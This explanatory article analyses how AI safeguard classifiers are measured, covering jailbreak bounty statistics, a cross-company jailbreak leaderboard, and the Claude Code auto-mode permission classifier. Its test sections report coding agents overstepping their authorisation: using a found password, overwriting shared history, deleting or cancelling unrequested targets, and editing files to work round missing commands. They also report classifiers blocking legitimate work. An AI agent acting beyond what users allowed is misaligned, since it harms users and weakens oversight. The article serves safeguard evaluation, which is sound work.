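If no tester breaks the classifier, the test gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to break it. Suppose the hypothetical company's twenty testers all fail in their 800 hours. If successes occur at a constant rate, the company can say with 95% confidence that such testers need at least 267 hours per success on average. If it counts people instead of hours, it can say with the same confidence that at most 14% of similar testers would succeed within 40 hours.

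### The Constitutional Classifiers++ tests

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems. In the table, a serious failure is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight questions. The intervals were calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that failures were independent.

| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per thousand queries | 95% interval (arithmetic) | Attacks that worked on all eight |
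|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0 |

The exchange classifier had less than half the failure rate of the older design it replaced, which Cunningham and colleagues present as a substantial improvement. The counts are too small to establish that. The two systems had 15 serious failures between them, and the exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both had the same true failure rate, it would have had 3.7 of the 15 failures on average. The chance of its having two or fewer is

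0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

So a split at least this favourable to the successor would arise by luck alone about one time in four. (This calculation and the next two are not from the paper.) For the final system against the older design, the figure is about one in seven. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with the older design's 13 in 695,000, and a split that favourable would arise by luck about 4% of the time. The newer designs as a group are therefore probably harder to defeat, though these data aren't enough to rank them.

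Even the pooled comparison has problems. One good tester may have found several of the failures, which would make them less informative than separate discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the test for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old ones for practice, and moved more of the reward to attacks that worked on every question. These changes should have helped testers find universal jailbreaks, so it is somewhat more impressive that testers found none. But the changes may also have discouraged work on less complete attacks.

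The query count could also favour a stricter classifier. It included only users with more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other things. A stricter classifier pushes more users above 5%, which adds queries to the total and lowers the failure rate.

The 1,736 hours of testing cover only the final system, which refused 0.05% of production traffic in shadow deployment. The tester who found its one serious failure reported needing 30 hours. Both figures are correct, but the 30 hours leaves out everyone who tried and failed. A single attacker probably won't succeed within a week, but a developer should worry about a hundred attackers working at once. Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours suggests that testers like these would need at least 580 hours on average to find one.

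An important limit of the bounty results is that they apply only to testers like those who took part. None of the five serious failures of the two-stage cascade worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. In a footnote, however, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Someone who saw only the bounty results, with 569,000 queries and no universal jailbreak, might have concluded that testers couldn't find one. The footnote doesn't give the experts' hours or number of queries, so readers can't calculate a success rate to compare with the others.

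### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Tests by one developer can't show how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same attacks on several companies' models. The group drew 1,000 attacks at random from a pool of more than 100 million, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects, such as chemistry or cyber attacks.

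| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The difference in counts is far too large to be due to chance. An attacker drawing at random would need to try about 16 attacks on average to find one that works on Grok, and about 56 for Gemini. For the other two models, the average would be at least 333, by the rule of three.

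The costs are harder to interpret. They depend on

price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

A company could therefore double its apparent robustness by doubling its prices. The result also depends on how the cost is calculated. For cyber attacks on Grok, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24, while the full report gives an estimate of $206 that allows for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. The count of zero is more reliable than the dollar figure reported with it, because the full report gives the same $14,200 limit for attackers who screen attacks cheaply first and for those who don't, although screening should reduce the cost.

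Grading errors may also be part of the reason the random attacks produced no universal jailbreaks in biology on any of the four models. Compared with human labels, FAR.AI's automated grader missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of successes at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would appear to work on only 67% of them, below the 75% required to count as universal. Grading errors can't fully explain the low counts, since ten of the expert-chosen attacks counted as universal in biology on an older version of Grok with the same grader. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the misses but argue that they don't change the comparison between models.

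FAR.AI tested whole systems through the companies' public interfaces, so an attack may have failed because the model refused, a classifier blocked it or another safeguard stopped it. The result for Claude Fable 5 therefore can't be credited to Anthropic's classifiers alone.

The leaderboard also doesn't test systems against adaptive attackers. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They call their standard a minimum. A system that falls below it lacks defences that other companies already use, but one that meets it may still fail against an attacker who adapts. Even without adaptation, skill seems to make attacks much more effective. On Grok, 77% of the 500 attacks chosen by experts were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones.

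### Why field data still matter

Even if a good enough attacker can defeat most classifiers, it is still worth measuring recall on ordinary traffic, because most misuse takes no more skill than typing a harmful request or copying a jailbreak from a forum. The exact share is unknown, since nobody can count the misuse that goes undetected, but a classifier that stops only unskilled users may still prevent most of the harm on a general chat app.

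Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges on the company's app each month come from such users, and the other 5 come from one expert. Raising recall on the 95 from 80% to 90% would stop nine or ten more harmful exchanges, while stopping the expert completely would prevent at most five. A red-team test would measure progress against the expert but could miss the larger improvement, because its testers don't behave like the other users.

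For a policy on biological weapons, where one success could do enormous damage, the expert's five exchanges could matter more than the rest of the month's traffic. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes judging whether safeguards are adequate against different threat actors for each major way a model is offered, since a model's safeguards may differ between platforms. A company could follow this by reporting recall on live traffic for ordinary users and hours to first failure for experts, without averaging the two.

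The groups also affect each other, because ordinary users can copy a working method once an expert publishes it. Recall measured before then no longer applies. After a red-team test, the company should therefore search its recent traffic for the same failures, add them to the cases it plants in the live system, and measure recall again after any fix.

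## One classifier tested by its developer and by outsiders

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and warns that people who see too many stop paying attention. The article presents "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic, companies it hired and unaffiliated academics have since tested this classifier, and published miss rates range from under 6% to 81%.

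### What the classifier sees

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode uses fixed rules to approve actions that can't change the system, such as reading or searching files, and actions the user has chosen to always allow. It also approves edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those through version control, which records every change. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and edits to files outside that folder.

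In March 2026 the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a written policy, run in two stages. The first stage gives only a yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, where the same model reasons before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which might contain planted instructions. Without those results, the classifier can't always check the details of an action. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

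After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return control to the user. A separate probe scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if it finds a prompt injection.

### Anthropic's first results

Anthropic published three error rates in March. The intervals in the last column are arithmetic from its figures.

| Test data | Error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval, both stages |
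|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' sessions | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It corresponds to nine misses in 52, so the true rate for such cases could be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. The 6.6% for the first stage doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

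The second stage removes about 810 of the first stage's 850 false alarms but adds five or six misses among the 52. Anthropic chose this tradeoff because a classifier that blocked 8.5% of harmless actions would constantly interrupt work.

The synthetic cases were easier, and the intervals for the two miss rates are far enough apart that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Sending passwords to an unknown web address breaks the policy almost regardless of what the user asked for, whereas the real cases usually depended on whether the user had consented. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Pooling all 1,052 cases would give a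 miss rate of 6.3%, but that figure would mostly reflect the easier synthetic cases.

Even the 17% may be too low for new cases. The 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, and it kept the agent's explanations out partly because including them lowered performance on the same set. The cases are therefore not an external dataset in the sense used here.

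The 0.4% false-positive rate is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't say whether people reviewed the 40 or so blocked actions, some of which may have been correct to block. It also doesn't say whether the 10,000 actions include those that the fixed rules approve automatically. If the rules approved half of them, the false-positive rate among actions the classifier evaluated would be 0.8%.

### The independent stress test

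In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in auto mode. The requests covered four tasks: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting branches (separate lines of work on the same code) and restarting services. They varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things the task affected, and how serious a mistake would be. The targets the agent was allowed to act on had names similar to those of targets it was meant to leave alone. In one case, the user's job was job-dev-4812-a and a job to leave alone was job-dev-4812-s.

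The agent made 253 changes. The table's totals come from the paper, and the other two rows follow from its percentages.

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| Actions the classifier judged | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Total | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unauthorised changes, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). It also blocked 22 of 111 authorised changes, a false-positive rate of 19.8%.

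In the middle row, the classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it judged and 32% of the authorised ones. This result is worse than either rate alone suggests, because across the whole test a block was no sign that an action was unauthorised.

Auto mode was better at telling unauthorised actions from authorised ones in some tasks than the average suggests. The rates Ji and colleagues report imply that it blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised job cancellations and 6 of 57 authorised ones. Service restarts worsened the average because auto mode often blocked legitimate restarts on production systems, the ones customers use. The agent then retried the blocked commands one at a time, and each retry could add another false positive.

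### Where the gap between 17% and 81% comes from

File edits account for a small part of the gap. Excluding them lowers the miss rate from 81.0% to 70.3%. Anthropic exempted these edits on purpose, whereas Ji and colleagues count an unauthorised change however the agent makes it. The test environment also encouraged edits. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job or deleting a stored file, it edited the project file that listed those items. Such an edit would usually be harmless in a folder of ordinary source code. The 81.0% figure is therefore the relevant one for a company that keeps live settings in its project folders, while 70.3% is more useful to an engineer trying to improve the classifier.

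Anthropic's 52 cases were serious enough for someone to refuse or flag them, whereas Ji and colleagues count any change to a target outside the permitted list as unauthorised, even in a low-risk environment. This difference matters less than one might expect, because auto mode also missed 74.7% of the unauthorised changes in Ji and colleagues' high-risk environments.

Differences in labelling don't explain much either. Anthropic's labels came from employees' refusals and later flags. Ji and colleagues listed the permitted and protected targets for every request and had Claude Opus judge each action against that list. People checked 50 of the judgements and disagreed with six. Reversing those six lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%, though this leaves the other 203 judgements unchanged. Even if the same share, 12%, of all 253 judgements were wrong, and every error had counted a permitted action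 as a miss, the rate would still be 76%.

That leaves the difficulty of the requests. Ji and colleagues made theirs ambiguous on purpose and fairly warn against comparing their results directly with Anthropic's 17%. But their test still covers behaviour that Anthropic said auto mode should block. Anthropic's examples include an agent that deletes branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches" and one that guesses which job to cancel. On Ji and colleagues' versions of these tasks, auto mode missed 77.3% and 53.1% of unauthorised changes, respectively.

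A company could combine the two figures if it knew what share of the dangerous actions its agents attempted resembled the stress test, but nobody has published that share. If it were one in ten, and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the company could expect the classifier to miss 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 23%, of the dangerous actions.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a different weakness. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, an agent had to run a tool whose code secretly destroyed a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a classifier that reads only the command can't tell the two apart. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the harmless twins.

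Wu and colleagues ran Anthropic's software with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier, so their results are not for the product people use. Anthropic's models might do better or worse under the same rules. The paper also presents a competing system, which first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and then judges its effects. This system did much better, with harm in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, but its inventors built the benchmark to expose this weakness.

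### From a miss rate to a comparison

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, offered the mode as a safer alternative to turning permission checks off. The March article said that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a different standard, whether the mode is "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts", and reported that it matched or beat manual review on every measure.

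The main evidence is an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a practice environment. At one point, a permission prompt showed them a clearly dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts are enough to fill in the full table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
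| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. Having a typical user review the commands that auto mode allows would probably add little, since testers caught only 6 of the 116 it allowed. They got worse with repetition, as their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

It is less certain how far this applies to real work. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful, but their own code wasn't at risk, which could have made them less careful. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. Each of the 1,053 people counts as a separate test for the human result, but showing the same command to 35 people is closer to one test of the classifier than to 35. If there were only 30 distinct commands, the interval around the classifier's 89% would widen from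 87–91% to roughly 74–97%.

A bigger omission is the false-positive rate. The August article gives no new figure, although Anthropic had changed the classifier since March. The rate matters because a rule that blocked everything would have beaten both the testers and auto mode. The article cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier is useful in practice. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes a Gusto engineer who found the blocks in his own sessions sensible. However, the 10% figure includes both correct blocks and false positives.

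Anthropic also compared real sessions that used manual approval with ones that used auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

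The harm rates are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't show which mode leads to more harm overall. If there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 1% of the manual ones and 3% of the auto mode ones, then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic publishes neither the flag rates nor the number of sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Some of these differences could make manual approval look safer. For instance, auto mode sessions may be longer, which gives the agent more time to do damage.

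For people who already approve everything, a comparison with the average user is useful, arguably more so than an absolute miss rate. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and auto mode must be an improvement on that. But this is a low standard, since a classifier that caught only 20% of dangerous commands could also be said to beat these testers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and one of the Gusto engineers in Vorwerck's article does so.

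The comparison also doesn't account for how many dangerous actions the agent attempts. In the experiment, 86% of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11% got past auto mode, so attempts would have to rise nearly eightfold before auto mode let more through. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions, but that doesn't mean it makes nine times as many dangerous attempts, and the business teams using auto mode complete only about 25% more code changes. Auto mode probably still lets fewer dangerous commands through despite the extra work, but Anthropic could settle this by publishing the number of serious incidents per thousand hours of agent work.

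### Ten tries at 72 scenarios

To test for prompt injection, Anthropic hired an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and did not show them to Anthropic. In each scenario, the agent comes across planted instructions that could lead it to do something harmful, such as leak data or commit fraud. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent with a comparable reviewer, 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

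If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario differ only in the model's random sampling, so their results tend to agree. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is ρ, the effective sample size is 720 / (1 + 9ρ).

| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
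| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.9 | 79 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The data can't show which row is right, because every run had the same result. The last row is the cautious choice. If 3% of all possible scenarios worked every time and the rest never did, a random sample of 72 would have an 11% chance of including none that worked. Running each of the 72 a thousand times wouldn't change that. Repeats are still worth doing, because they catch attacks that work only sometimes. An attack with a 20% chance of succeeding on each run has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

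*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a benchmark of whether guardrails respect a user's authorisation, handles this well. It has 160 test inputs, made by placing 40 scenarios in four contexts each, and states that its counts refer to inputs, not independent scenarios.

The Trajectory Labs result is also weak evidence about the classifier itself. With permission checks off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average (two of 2,160 attempts, if that average covers the same three models), so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) rightly describes the effect of the guard it studied as "uncalibrated", because in 288 Claude Code runs the agent never proposed an unauthorised action, even without protection. To measure what a classifier adds, a tester needs attacks that regularly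 succeed when the classifier is off.

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and had not adapted them to auto mode. In August 2026 an outside researcher reported successful attacks on Claude Code in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Both results can be true, since a new attack may not resemble any of the 72 in the set.

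The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, quotes a member of the Claude Code team who suggested calling the August article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The "lethal trifecta" refers to agents that can read private data, encounter untrusted content and send information out. The test doesn't support that title, because its results are consistent with a 4% attack success rate on new scenarios.

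### Who can test what

| Tester | What they have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Real traffic, incident records and every version of the classifier | Independence |
| Testers the developer hires | Permission to attack, and test cases the developer hasn't seen | Freedom from the developer's money, and often control over publication |
| Unaffiliated researchers | Freedom to choose the test and publish the result | Real traffic, the classifier's internal records and sometimes permission to attack |

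No outsider could have produced Anthropic's 0.4% figure, because it required 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had little reason to look for the requests on which its product did worst. Ji and colleagues looked for them and found the problem with file edits, which doesn't show up in Anthropic's published error rates.

Outsiders may need permission for other kinds of tests. A company's terms of service can forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and a researcher who ignores them may lose the account or face legal threats. Ji and colleagues' requests came from a cooperative imaginary user, so a study like theirs is less likely to break such terms than a study of prompt injection. A developer that wants credible evidence on attacks should publish an exemption for good-faith research and let researchers publish whatever they find.

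Hired testers can combine access with some independence. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never received. According to Anthropic, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks combined, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

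Only the private attacks show whether the fix generalises. If the miss rate on them also started at 12%, it fell to about 0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%, or 7.8%. This is the best evidence in the case that the classifier improved, but the rates come from the customer. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) doesn't publish any rates. It lists problems that developers of such monitors still face, including what it means for a user to authorise an action. That problem also caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March.

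### What a report has to disclose

A reader who wants to judge a result, or repeat the test, needs the following.

| Disclosure | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Models, software version, settings and dates | Whether the tested system is the one in use |
| Which actions skip the classifier | Whether to blame the classifier or the rules around it for a miss |
| Where the cases came from, and whether anyone tuned the system on them | Whether the result is likely to hold on new cases |
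| Who labelled them, by what rule, and how often labellers disagreed | What counts as a miss |
| Numbers of distinct scenarios, repeats, crashes and excluded runs | How wide the interval should be |
| Misses and false alarms for the same version | Whether recall rose only because the classifier blocks more |
| Results with the classifier switched off | How much of the protection comes from the classifier |
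| Who paid, who could stop publication, and which tests remain unpublished | Whether readers are seeing only the good results |

This product changes quickly, so test results may not apply to later versions. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205 in July. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. Ji and colleagues' results date from April, before Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, so the 81% may also be out of date. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but noted that the published data apply only to Claude Code.

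Ji and colleagues printed the permitted targets for all 128 requests, which lets anyone dispute a label but also lets a developer train on the cases. A tester could instead publish a random half of the cases and keep the other half private for testing the next version. If the miss rate then fell from 81% to 30% on the public half but only to 70% on the private half, most of the improvement would be specific to the published cases.
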